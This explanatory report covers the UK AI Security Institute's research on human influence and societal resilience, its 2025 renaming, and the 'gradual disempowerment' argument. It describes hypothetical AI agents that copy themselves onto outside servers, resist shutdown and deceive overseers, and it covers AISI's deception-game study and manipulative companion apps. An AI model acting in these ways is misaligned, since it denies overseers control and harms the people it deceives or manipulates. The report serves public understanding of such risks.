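# Societal resilience and human influence research at the UK AI Security Institute

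## What is the institute, and what does gradual loss of human agency mean?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced AI systems and researches the risks they pose. Rishi Sunak's government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it took its present name on 14 February 2025, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. Much of its work is on what criminals could do with AI, or whether a system could escape its operators' control. Two other research streams concern the wider public. In its list of research areas, AISI describes *human influence* as covering how AI could change people's views and reduce individual autonomy, and *societal resilience* as covering how society can hold up as AI spreads through critical sectors.

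Researchers outside the institute have worked out a worry close to those questions in more detail. They fear that people could gradually lose their say over their own lives and institutions to AI, without any machine rebelling. AISI's limited powers restrict what it can do about this.

### Powers and access

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding document from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gave AISI three jobs: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on safety, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. According to the document, AISI "is not a regulator", does not certify any system as safe and is not responsible for decisions to release one. If its scientists find something alarming in a model, they can tell the developer and ministers, but the developer decides what to do. The document also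 set four early priorities for testing: misuse, societal impacts, weak safeguards and loss of control. Societal impacts included psychological effects, manipulation, persuasion, bias and trust in institutions, so AISI was interested in ordinary users from the start.

AISI is a directorate within a government department and has more than 100 technical staff. For most of its existence, it was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026 the prime minister divided that department's functions among other departments, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, would take responsibility for AISI. AISI's directors are now Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

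The institute's most valuable privilege is being allowed to test leading companies' models before release. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI relies on goodwill for this access and that only legislation could let it compel a company to share a model. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until a US review, according to a Politico story relayed by Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Washington had dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day,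 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the gap at 17 days, which British ministers had no legal means to shorten.

In May 2026 an MP told a minister that relying on voluntary commitments through AISI was not enough. According to Westminster Brief, the minister replied that existing regulations apply to AI at the point of use, and mentioned new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. A letter on the UK Parliament committee site asked ministers whether the same commitments were still sufficient after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government said it will legislate on AI "where needed", on evidence of serious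 gaps.

These problems hinder research on how AI affects its users less than they hinder pre-release testing, because a team can recruit volunteers and run an experiment on a chatbot that is already on sale. Studying how millions of people use chatbots outside experiments is harder because the companies hold the logs.

### The gradual disempowerment hypothesis

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) named the worry about a gradual loss of human agency and argued for it in detail. It appeared in late January 2025, about two weeks before AISI changed its name. One of its six authors, Nora Ammann, listed an affiliation with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research in the UK, but the paper does not state the position of ARIA or the government.

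Kulveit and colleagues make six claims about what happens if AI just keeps getting better at the things people now do. Most writing on catastrophic AI risk is instead about people who misuse AI or systems that deceive their makers and seize power.

Their first claim is that today's economies, governments and cultures mostly give people things they want, such as food, schools and songs, but that nothing built into these systems ensures they will keep doing so. They call a system that gives people what they want *aligned*, a word AI researchers usually use for machines. An aligned system in this sense isn't necessarily just, and it may not work for everyone.

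The second claim is that human participation keeps these systems serving human interests. People influence them deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott or choose one shop over another. They also influence them without trying, because the systems cannot run without people, and the paper suggests that this unplanned influence matters more. In the US economy, for example, consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, and pay for labour has accounted for about 60% of output for over a century. People earn money by doing useful work and then spend it, so a firm that wants their money has to make something they want, even if nobody in the supply chain cares about the customer.

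States depend on people too. A government needs workers to tax, officials to run its offices and soldiers to defend it. If it needs an educated workforce, it has a reason to build schools, and if it needs a motivated army, it has a reason to extend political rights, an argument the paper takes partly from the historical sociologist Charles Tilly. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and those people can refuse orders. The paper uses *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue, to show what happens when a state depends less on its people. These states need their citizens' taxes less and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, so ordinary citizens have less influence over them. Culture is constrained in a similar but looser way, since an ideology that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear with them.

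The third claim is that people's influence, both deliberate and unplanned, would shrink if AI did the work. Wages would disappear and, without redistribution on an unprecedented scale, so would household spending, leaving firms to look for other customers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to educate people. Automated police and military units would not refuse orders on grounds of conscience, and a state with good enough surveillance might stop a protest before it put any pressure on the government. AI could write songs and news and keep people company, so ideas would no longer need healthy people to spread them.

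This outcome can come about without anyone wanting it. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that does not, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defences has to worry about a rival that relies on AI. People stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which makes the machines more necessary. The paper describes a mild form, *relative disempowerment*, in which people may be richer than ever while they decide less and less. In the harsh form, *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

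The fourth claim is that AI would worsen faults the systems already have. For example, online platforms already profit from addictive content and run tests to find more of it. AI would pursue such rewards more skilfully, widening the gap between what is profitable and what people want. *Gradual disempowerment*, a plain-language profile of the argument by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes AI systems pursuing measures of success that do not quite match what is good for people.

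Fifth, problems in one part of society spread to others. A company that profits from replacing its staff with AI has the money and the motive to lobby for laws that let it replace more of them, and to shape public opinion so that this seems normal. If it succeeds, it grows and can lobby harder. The tobacco industry influenced governments and public attitudes in this way for decades. Attempts to fix an economic problem can also move it into politics. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people have enough to live on, but they depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

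The sixth claim is that if the economy, the state and culture all drift away from human interests, people will become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive. On this account, the loss could be permanent. Past regimes have done appalling things, but they still needed people, and those that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed. People have corrected bad institutions through strikes, protests and refusals to obey, which work largely because the institutions need the people involved. If an institution no longer needs people, they lose these ways of correcting it. A society might not notice when this happened, since its economy would still be growing.

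The paper reports no experiments, calls the risk substantial but doesn't quantify it, and draws on history that only partly resembles the future it describes. It acknowledges that the influence people have because they are needed is hard to appreciate, since it has never been absent. To make the idea easier to test, it proposes tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the share of popular content that people create, and how common and deep relationships with AI become.

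### Three different losses

*Human agency* means people's ability to form their own views, make their own decisions and have those decisions shape what happens. Any of these can fail, and arguments about AI often conflate the different failures.

A person can lose autonomy to a chatbot even when the institutions around them are working well. For example, a man might ask an AI companion whether to leave his job, then whether to keep seeing his friends, and after some months do whatever it suggests. The cause might be *manipulation*, which works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, whereas *persuasion* offers reasons that a person can inspect. It could also be *overreliance*, which means depending on AI more than its reliability justifies, or *emotional dependence*, an attachment so strong that people are distressed when they lose the system or keep using it despite harm.

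Humanity can gradually lose influence over its institutions while everyone's judgement stays intact. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a corporate board that tries to change direction against its AI's advice, and the share price plummets because the AI had a far better strategy. The directors formed their own view and acted on it, but after that loss, they and their competitors will probably avoid going against AI advice.

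An abrupt loss of control requires an AI system that acts against its overseers. For example, an *AI agent* (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or code) might, within days, copy itself onto outside servers and work around every attempt to shut it down. British officials use "loss of control" in this sense. The 2023 founding document listed deceiving human operators, self-replication and adapting to human attempts to intervene, and in October 2026 the Cabinet Office described the risk as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight.

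These losses can contribute to one another. Kulveit and colleagues list propaganda bots and artificial companions among the ways humans could lose control of culture, so a large number of cases like the man with the companion would matter to their argument. But evidence of one loss isn't necessarily evidence of another. An experiment could show that a chatbot changes people's minds without showing that voters or workers have lost influence over their institutions. They could also lose that influence through automation alone, even if nobody's mind changed.

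### Objections and replies

People gave similar warnings about earlier machines, which put some workers out of their jobs but left most of society better off. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may be different because earlier technology took over only narrow tasks. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to know what to calculate, and AI may come to do both. If plenty of work remains that only people can do, or that customers want people to do, then workers keep their wages and leverage, and the third claim is much weaker. Healthy wages today would not show that this will happen, because in a simplified model in the paper, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete.

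People might not notice and stop a gradual loss of human agency, mainly because its early stages look like success. In a scenario from 80,000 Hours, a financial firm's AI traders beat human ones, politicians use AI advisers to win elections, and their rivals copy them. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies that benefit from the change gain influence over policy and public opinion. People could therefore react late, though this is not inevitable, and Kulveit and colleagues believe that intervention is still possible.

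People might also stop working and live on shares in AI companies, government transfers or a universal basic income. The paper accepts that this could keep everyone comfortable, but argues that comfortable people can still lose influence and that their ownership may not last. It cites an essay by Beren Millidge on the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. It also cites the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on the possibility that people become too weak to preserve property rights. The aristocracy better illustrates the milder outcome, since the landowners lost their dominant position but, as a class, kept the means to live.

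*Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that elections will continue but mean less, even though citizens hold their votes and legal rights whether or not anyone needs their labour. Politicians would rely on AI to tell them what laws to pass, how to draft them and what the current law is. Legislation could become too complex for citizens to follow, and a state that needs little from its voters would face few consequences for ignoring them. The paper also doubts that the economy, culture and the state would keep one another in check, since the channels through which governments restrain companies also let companies capture governments. The argument relies heavily on a comparison with rentier states, which provide mixed evidence. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that well-rooted institutions can survive large oil revenues. But Norwegians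 still pay taxes and staff their own army, courts and ministries, so Norway does not fully test what happens when a state needs little from its citizens.

Some skeptics accept that humans would gradually lose agency but deny that this would be a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours allows that people might flourish under benevolent machine management, or might one day choose to hand the future to AI successors they consider worthy. It worries about an accidental handover that few people would endorse. It also says it is very uncertain how likely any of these scenarios are.

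The most hopeful objection is that AI might give people more influence, for example by explaining a bill to a voter or arguing a tenant's case against a landlord's lawyers. 80,000 Hours lists among its reasons for doubt the idea that, if people avoid the other dangers of advanced AI, the technology will help them deal with this one too. Kulveit and colleagues partly agree. They propose AI delegates that represent a person's interests and can keep up with automated competitors, along with faster and more representative democratic processes. But they think it is not enough for AI to faithfully do what its makers intend. Such AI will serve a company that wants fewer staff or a ministry that wants fewer protests just as faithfully. Limits on AI also cost money, so firms have a reason to dodge them and countries have a reason not to adopt them. The disagreement comes down to whether many people,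 each with a loyal and capable assistant, would gain collective power or only compete harder against one another. Kulveit and colleagues leave that open, and write that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the gradual loss of human agency.

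## What did the February 2025 renaming change?

Ministers' priorities partly determine whether AISI can study a gradual loss of human agency. When Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the institute in February 2025, his department said that AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. AISI did stop looking at bias, on which it had published little for a year, but it continued to study other effects of AI on society. Some commentators wrongly concluded that it had stopped studying these effects altogether.

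### A wide remit and a small body of work

In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak said he wanted the institute to explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. The launch announcement, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, described the same range and gave humanity losing control of AI as the extreme case. Matt Clifford, who represented Sunak in preparing the 2023 AI summit, agreed that unacceptable bias was a safety risk when the chair of a Commons committee asked him, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

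In the founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology expected AISI's work on societal impacts to include looking for systemic discrimination, partly by studying usage data and incident reports after a model's release. It also suggested that AISI might build tools to detect bias in training data, or find ways to stop personalised assistants from putting people in filter bubbles.

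AISI did test for bias early on, and described the results in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). It first repeated a 2023 study of image generators on newer models and found that the pictures were better but still relied on stereotypes. It then tested whether a language model's career advice to teenagers changed with their sex or their parents' occupations. The researchers invented teenagers with various interests, hobbies and personalities, and had the model act as a friend who recommends a career, as some companion apps do. In the published example, the teenager liked French and history. With affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%.

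The researchers chose careers because bad advice there could cost someone money, whereas many earlier bias tests didn't measure anything so concrete. But this was one striking example from a set of demonstrations for the 2023 summit, which AISI said were not meant as robust research. It doesn't show how often models gave biased advice to real teenagers.

In the same document, AISI said that its next studies of societal impacts would shift to psychological and epistemic effects, meaning what AI does to people's minds and to what they know and believe. This was in February 2024, a year before the renaming and under a different government. In *Updates on AISI's work*, a dated list of the institute's posts, no title between then and the renaming mentions bias. AISI does not publish everything it does, so some work on bias may have continued.

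AISI hired Christopher Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, to lead the societal work. In the progress report *AI Safety Institute*, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth (2024), wrote that the work would cover how interacting with AI affects people and what tasks they use it for at work and in private. An undated job advert from the AI Safety Institute listed the Societal Impacts team's core topics as AI that assists criminals, undermines trust in information, harms psychological wellbeing or helps people carry out *social engineering*, which means tricking someone into giving up information or access.

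The main public result from this period was a survey that AISI and the polling company Deltapoll ran in March 2024, asking 1,583 UK adults how human-like a chatbot should be. AISI published the results that September in *Should AI systems behave like people?*. Because people tend to agree with survey statements, half the respondents saw each statement in one form and half saw it reversed. After removing those who gave no usable answers, AISI analysed 1,498 responses and weighted them to match the census.

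Respondents were most firmly against relationships with AI. About 65% objected to people forming them even if they relieved loneliness, and 17% disagreed. Some 61% did not want a chatbot to express joy or loneliness and 19% thought this was fine, but 52% had no problem with a stock phrase such as "happy to help". In customer service, 68% wanted to know whether they were dealing with a person or a machine. These opinions do not show how chatbots affect the people who use them. About a third of respondents had never used one, and the questions covered only text because few people had yet talked to AI by voice.

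AISI was meanwhile trying to widen its work from individual users to whole institutions. In May 2024 Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, offered up to £8.5 million in research grants. The UK government's announcement, *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*, described the grants as a way to "broaden the Institute's remit" to *systemic AI safety*, which concerns how society, its institutions and its infrastructure can adapt to AI. One example was to curb fake images by intervening on the platforms that spread them rather than the models that make them.

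Applications opened in October 2024, after Labour took office. The AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* asked what could go wrong when schools, hospitals and banks adopt frontier AI, or when many AI agents interact. It also invited proposals on misinformation and changes in the labour market. Kulveit and colleagues raise questions much closer to these than to whether a model can help a hacker.

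Still, this was a small part of what AISI published. Only the survey and the grants call, out of 25 posts on its list from February 2024 until the renaming, were mainly about AI's effects on society, judging by their titles and summaries. Most of the others concerned testing methods, safeguards, dangerous capabilities and partnerships. Ilott and Leung, AISI's director and chief technology officer, reviewed its work in *Our First Year* in November 2024 and named "the impacts on society" last among five areas in which it had built tests.

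### What ministers announced

Kyle announced the new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, a few days after Britain declined to sign the declaration from an AI summit in Paris. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, starting with the use of AI to make images of child abuse. AISI had studied crime before, as the old job advert makes clear, but crime now had its own team and a partner ministry.

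Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said it had focused on security from the start. In a television interview reported by Brooksl for ITN, Kyle said he was changing the name to be honest with the public about what AISI was already doing. He had worked with the institute for six or seven months and mentioned its research on chemical, biological and radiological threats.

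His speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, was more pointed. He said that AISI's staff were scientists, not politicians, and that they "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". He also said that they wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic. Abrupt loss of control therefore remained within AISI's remit.

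Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons committee on science, innovation and technology. He wrote that the new name matched what the public would expect of such a body and that he had told AISI to test models from any country, whether open or closed. He added that his department was dealing with questions of bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination, and through its work on *AI assurance*, which he described as ensuring that the economy adopts AI safely and responsibly.

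Kyle was not quite consistent about how much was changing. In February's press release, his department said that AISI "will not focus" on bias or freedom of speech, which sounds like a cut. His written statement to Parliament on the day of the letter, *AI Security Institute* (2025), says that AISI's work "doesn't centre on" them and that the new name reflected priorities the team had always had. AISI's publications mostly support the second version. It had published nothing obviously about freedom of speech, and its known work on bias dated from the 2023 summit. But Kyle's statement leaves out that AISI did the work on bias because a prime minister asked for it.

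The press release, speech, letter and written statement also don't mention chatbots that manipulate people, emotional dependence on AI, or workers who lose their jobs to it. Ministers neither excluded these subjects nor promised to keep them. Kyle came closest when he promised to protect citizens from people who would use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life", which could cover propaganda but doesn't obviously cover a companion app. He also didn't mention the plan to give AISI a basis in law, which Ilott and Leung had called a critical step three months earlier.

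### The reaction

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies AI and society, was the most prominent critic. He was "deeply concerned" that AISI's scope no longer included bias, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and feared that the government would not address a range of harms it had promised to tackle through AISI. In UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, he linked the change to the UK's refusal to sign the Paris declaration and saw both as part of a move from safety to national security.

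Birtwistle also warned that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI. The government defended the new focus on similar grounds, arguing that tighter security would give people confidence in AI and speed up its adoption. They disagreed about which failures would most damage public trust. A bioweapon attack would be far worse than a biased decision about someone's benefits, but many more people are likely to experience biased decisions.

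Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, called the change a downgrade of ethics. He worried about the data that companies use to train their models. He argued that if the government stopped looking into that data, the biggest internet platforms would make choices about it without democratic scrutiny.

Some journalists went further. Meyer (2025) wrote in Fortune, in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, that AISI was no longer monitoring societal risks and no longer seemed to be focusing on the possibility of AI running amok. The trade publication Computing likewise said, in *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, that AISI would turn from bias, free speech and "the risks of AI" to cybersecurity and crime. Kyle's speech in Munich contradicts the claim about AI running amok. The claim about societal risks was a reasonable guess from a press release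 that hardly mentioned them.

Meyer thought that Britain was aligning itself with Donald Trump, who had returned to the White House that January and quickly withdrawn his predecessor's executive order on AI. The evidence for this is circumstantial, and Kyle gave a different reason. But the timing fits, and both governments were talking more about opportunity and less about safety. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance had said that he wasn't there to talk about AI safety. Meyer's view would also explain why Kyle's department disowned work on free speech that AISI does not seem to have been doing.

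Another critic, Heidy Khlaaf, was concerned about AISI's new partnership with the defence ministry's scientists. She is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group often critical of the AI industry. Khlaaf (2025) welcomed the prospect of AISI investigating the dangers of military AI, such as the theft of sensitive training data, but feared that superficial checks would lead to these systems being approved before they were ready. She also argued that evaluators must be insulated from partnerships with industry. On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models AISI tests, to look for uses of AI in public services. Khlaaf's statement does not mention bias or wider social harms, so it does not support the claim that AISI had abandoned them.

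Others thought even the old institute had worried too much about risk. Ayesha Bhatti, head of UK and EU digital policy at the Center for Data Innovation think tank, said in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) that ministers should have created an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using AI.

In his letter, Kyle answered only part of Birtwistle's criticism. He named two programmes that deal with bias, so the government had not dropped the subject. But as he described them, neither involves testing the most advanced models for bias before companies release them. AISI was unusually well placed to do that because it had early access to models, and Kyle did not say that anyone else would do it. He also wrote that his department was addressing freedom of speech, but neither of his examples has much to do with it.

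### What the May 2025 agenda kept

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published on 6 May 2025, less than three months after the renaming, is the best evidence on the rival claims. It lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science (research that could also help someone make weapons), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The list omits bias, but its last two areas show that AISI had not given up on societal risks.

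However, the agenda gave the two societal streams less prominence than other risks. In its introduction, AISI listed cyber, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems as examples of the most serious risks it studied, but mentioned neither societal stream. AISI also said that it favours risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security. Mass manipulation would clearly qualify, but a slow loss of confidence in one's own judgement fits those criteria less clearly.

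Most of the old societal impacts work has a recognisable successor in the agenda, and only the work on bias does not. Research on how talking to AI affects people became human influence. Research on what people use AI for became part of societal resilience, and crime became a separate stream.

Human influence research largely continued the psychological and epistemic work that AISI had announced in February 2024, now with large experiments. AISI's agenda cited the 2024 chatbot survey as an example of the stream's work, and the AI Security Institute web page for human influence lists the survey as its earliest item. The old team name also stayed in use for a time after the renaming. The AI Security Institute's undated job advert, *Strategy & Delivery Adviser*, described a Societal Impacts team that studied how AI could influence what people "believe, decide, and do".

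AISI called societal resilience "a new research activity for 2025", and the oldest posts on the stream's AISI page date from July of that year. One is about future crime. The other, *Navigating the uncharted*, sets out the stream's approach and argues that the greatest risks from new technologies usually come from how people deploy and adopt them.

Yet the idea was older than the stream. Donelan's grants were meant to improve society's resilience to AI, and the AI Security Institute's *AISI Research* page already advertised "societal resilience research" in a version whose newest post dates from September 2024. AISI also continued the grants after the renaming and announced 20 recipients in April 2025. So the new part was probably that the institute had its own research programme on a subject it had previously asked outsiders to study. AISI did not say which month of 2025 the programme began,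 so it may have planned it before Kyle chose the new name. Either way, it launched the stream publicly as a security institute, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the renaming ended its interest in society.

The ban on work about freedom of speech seems to have had little effect on research into misinformation, the other social harm Sunak had named. In September 2025 AISI published a study of whether chatbots misinform voters. The exclusion of bias could matter more, because bias overlaps with questions AISI still asks. In the agenda, AISI proposes to examine whether AI career advice helps or harms the people who take it. The earlier test with the French-loving teenager was similar, but the researchers also asked whether a richer child would have got different advice.

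## What were the two research streams asked to study?

AISI's human influence researchers study how AI affects the person using it, mainly through experiments on conversations. Its societal resilience researchers study what happens as businesses, public services and households adopt AI, mainly by collecting data on who uses it and for what. Both subjects relate to human agency. AISI wrote about "individual autonomy" in its May 2025 agenda and used the term "human agency" in a job advert a year later.

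The agenda only partly describes the two streams. The AI Security Institute called it a snapshot, listed only a sample of its planned projects, and withheld some of its methods and aims because the work is sensitive. When choosing subjects, the institute considered how severe a risk was, whether the most advanced AI made it particularly bad, and whether a government research body was best placed to develop a remedy.

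### Human influence

The AI Security Institute justified this stream by arguing that, as people hand more decisions to AI systems, the systems may become able to manipulate them openly or steer them subtly. This could "erode individual autonomy" and, at scale, let AI manipulate large groups of people and destabilise society.

AISI cited no evidence in this passage that people are delegating more and did not explain how delegation leads to influence, but the link is plausible. Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to find her a mortgage. She still signs the papers, but the assistant picks the three lenders she sees. If it favours one of them, she may never hear about a better deal, and the more of the search she leaves to it, the less able she is to notice. Even if the assistant is fair, she gives up some control because she no longer compares the lenders herself. The human influence stream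 is mostly about biased assistants. None of its listed projects measures how many decisions people hand over, a question closer to the societal resilience stream's work.

AISI was also vague about who does the influencing. Its problem statement is about AI systems themselves gaining the power to manipulate people, but the research description just below it is about how somebody could use AI systems to do so. The two cases would need different remedies. If a political campaign runs a deceptive chatbot, the authorities can act against the campaign, but if a model manipulates people without instructions, its developer has to train it differently. An experiment can still inform both cases, because it measures how people respond to what the chatbot writes.

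The stream mainly uses lab-based user studies, in which volunteers interact with an AI system and researchers measure how it affects them. AISI planned to use these studies to explore three vulnerabilities.

One topic was overt persuasion, deception and manipulation, which AISI defined as deliberate attempts to influence people so as to reduce their "autonomy of thought or action". That definition fits deception and manipulation better than persuasion, which leaves people free to weigh a reason and reject it. An experiment that records only how far opinions moved cannot distinguish between them, so researchers also have to examine what a chatbot told people and whether it was true.

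People are also vulnerable to *parasocial relationships*, which are one-sided emotional bonds with AI systems or virtual characters. Sociologists originally used the term for audiences who felt they knew a television performer. In the agenda, AISI worried about these bonds because they leave people open to social or emotional manipulation. For example, a companion app could tell a lonely man that it would miss him if he cancelled his subscription. AISI did not say whether the bonds would be a problem if nobody exploited them.

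The remaining vulnerability is to imperceptible influence, where an AI system manipulates someone's thoughts, feelings or behaviour for commercial or political ends without the person noticing. Surveys are little use because people cannot report an influence they did not notice. Studying it requires a *randomised controlled trial*, which assigns people to conditions by chance. For example, researchers could give half the volunteers a shopping assistant that quietly favours one brand, give the other half a neutral one, and compare what the two groups buy.

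For this stream, AISI also planned to study how persuasive AI is when it uses media such as sound and images as well as text. It would test models for *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants, because a system that lacks it will struggle to deceive people. It would also have people interact with AI that seeks a relationship with them, to find out whether long contact with a personalised system can change what they want or do. Another project, the only one on the list that explicitly allowed for AI benefiting people, would look at whether those who ask AI for advice on their health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off.

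The agenda describes one experiment in detail, a game for human and AI players. A detective chats freely with another player, the target, and has to work out the target's gender. The researchers tell the target either to be honest or to deceive, so the detective must ask questions that expose a lie. AISI built a chatbot that was as human-like as possible and could play either role. AISI hoped to learn from repeated rounds how well AI can extract personal information, which deceptive strategies it uses and whether some groups of people are easier to fool.

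Guessing a stranger's gender is a low-stakes task, partly because AISI wanted to study deception without harming anyone. Success in the game would not show that the same chatbot could persuade someone to hand over their savings. But AISI called the behaviours in the game "a critical link in the risk chain for loss of control", presumably because a system trying to escape oversight may have to deceive the people overseeing it. AISI also planned to apply its knowledge of human influence to cyber-attacks that rely on social engineering. The stream was therefore useful to its security work even if chatbots don't threaten anyone's autonomy, which may help explain why it fitted so easily into an institute that had just put "security" in its name.

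### Societal resilience

For this stream, the AI Security Institute wrote that the spread of advanced AI is "likely to cause significant disruption" to institutions and the social fabric. It also acknowledged that nobody clearly understood how critical sectors were using AI, how fast they would adopt it, or how well British society would cope, so the stream's first task was to study these questions.

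The societal resilience stream would concentrate on the sectors that most affect people's lives, especially where people meet AI in ways they cannot necessarily control or consent to. The human influence stream mostly misses this kind of lost agency. People who argue with a chatbot have at least chosen to open it, but patients have no such choice if a hospital uses AI to decide who is treated first, and neither do tenants if a landlord uses it to screen applicants.

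The agenda included plans for statistics on AI use along with interviews, case studies and field observations. The AI Security Institute's *Societal Resilience Data Scientist / Research Scientist*, an advert for some of the team's early posts, gave more detail. New staff would find and combine data on what consumers use AI for, how quickly society is adopting it, and incidents in which it causes trouble. The team would then advise policymakers and work with outside experts on remedies.

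AISI wanted to use this evidence to model how large-scale risks develop, and gave six examples:

- widespread human overreliance on AI systems
- unstable markets or communications when many AI agents interact
- harm to people's health or security from unreliable AI outputs
- a labour market that changes enough to make the economy unstable
- failures in vital national infrastructure that has AI built into its core systems
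- the effects of AI-generated content spreading on a mass scale

The list is very broad for a new team. Some items also leave open what would count as harm. For example, AISI described changes in the labour market as a threat to economic stability, but workers could lose much of their bargaining power while the economy remained stable.

### The narrower list of July 2025

On 24 July 2025, the AI Security Institute explained in *Navigating the uncharted* what the societal resilience team would work on first. The team would monitor how people deploy frontier AI in different settings and give the government evidence-based risk assessments. It would prioritise risks that current or near-term frontier AI makes possible and that could cause serious harm, and would focus on harms it believed it could track and mitigate.

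AISI used these criteria to choose four priorities. *Critical overreliance* means depending too much on AI for decisions about energy grids, supply chains or telecommunications, where a mistake might cause accidents or widespread failures. *Emotional dependence* concerns AI with human-like features, including companions, that could foster unhealthy attachments and make people easier to manipulate, particularly the young or vulnerable. *Fraud and crime* covers criminals who use AI to run more convincing scams, faster and on a larger scale. *Financial system instability* is the danger that AI agents' interconnected decisions will make markets more volatile and perhaps cause a crash.

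These priorities differ quite a lot from the six risks in the agenda, as this comparison shows.

| Risk | May 2025 agenda | July 2025 post |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | Widespread overreliance on AI | Priority, for critical decisions |
| Interacting AI agents | Markets and communications | Priority, for finance |
| Critical infrastructure | Separate risk | Part of critical overreliance |
| Labour market | Threat to economic stability | For monitoring only |
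| AI-generated content | Mass dissemination | For monitoring, within the "information ecosystem" |
| Unreliable outputs | Threat to health or security | No separate priority; AI in healthcare for monitoring |
| Emotional dependence | Related work under human influence | Priority |
| Fraud and crime | Separate criminal misuse stream | Priority |

The change to overreliance matters most for human agency. "Widespread human overreliance" could include millions of people who stop checking what AI tells them about their own lives, whereas the July examples are about the operators of vital systems. If a grid engineer trusts a wrong reading and the power goes out, everyone knows that something has failed. There may be no such obvious failure when many people let a chatbot decide where they should live, and it would be harder to show that anyone had been harmed.

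Emotional dependence moved in the other direction. In the agenda, AISI mentioned one-sided bonds as something a manipulator could exploit, but in July it treated unhealthy dependence as a harm in its own right, which gave the two streams a shared subject. AISI had listed criminal misuse as a separate area in May, but it filed its 3 July post on future crimes under societal resilience.

AISI did not explain why it left labour-market change off the list. Economists already track employment and wages, so a complete lack of data can hardly be the reason. Perhaps AISI thought that serious harm was too far off, or that it could do little to prevent such harm. In February 2026 it did publish a pilot study of AI and productivity in common workplace tasks, carried out alongside the government's new Future of Work Unit, but it filed the study under "Analysis".

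The July post also set out four steps:

1. Map which sectors and groups use frontier AI and for which tasks, including uses that are unapproved or that developers did not anticipate.
2. Measure which people and systems are most at risk, what makes them vulnerable, and how harm to individuals could cascade into a wider crisis.
3. Build indicators and data systems to follow the risks as AI improves and spreads.
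4. Test possible remedies, from technical safeguards to policies, to see what works in practice.

The question about cascading harm, or how damage to individuals might add up to damage to institutions, is the most relevant to gradual disempowerment. An experiment on separate volunteers cannot show this connection. The question is also probably the hardest on the list, because researchers have to follow both the people and the institutions over time.

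The AI Security Institute (AISI) has no power over companies, and its work on remedies reflects this. It wrote that its proposals were for many groups, including governments, regulators, researchers and communities of users, as well as the companies that build frontier AI. For example, a bank regulator could limit what trading agents may do without waiting for a developer to change its model. AISI also argued that government should study these questions because the work might not happen otherwise.

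### How AISI described the work in 2026

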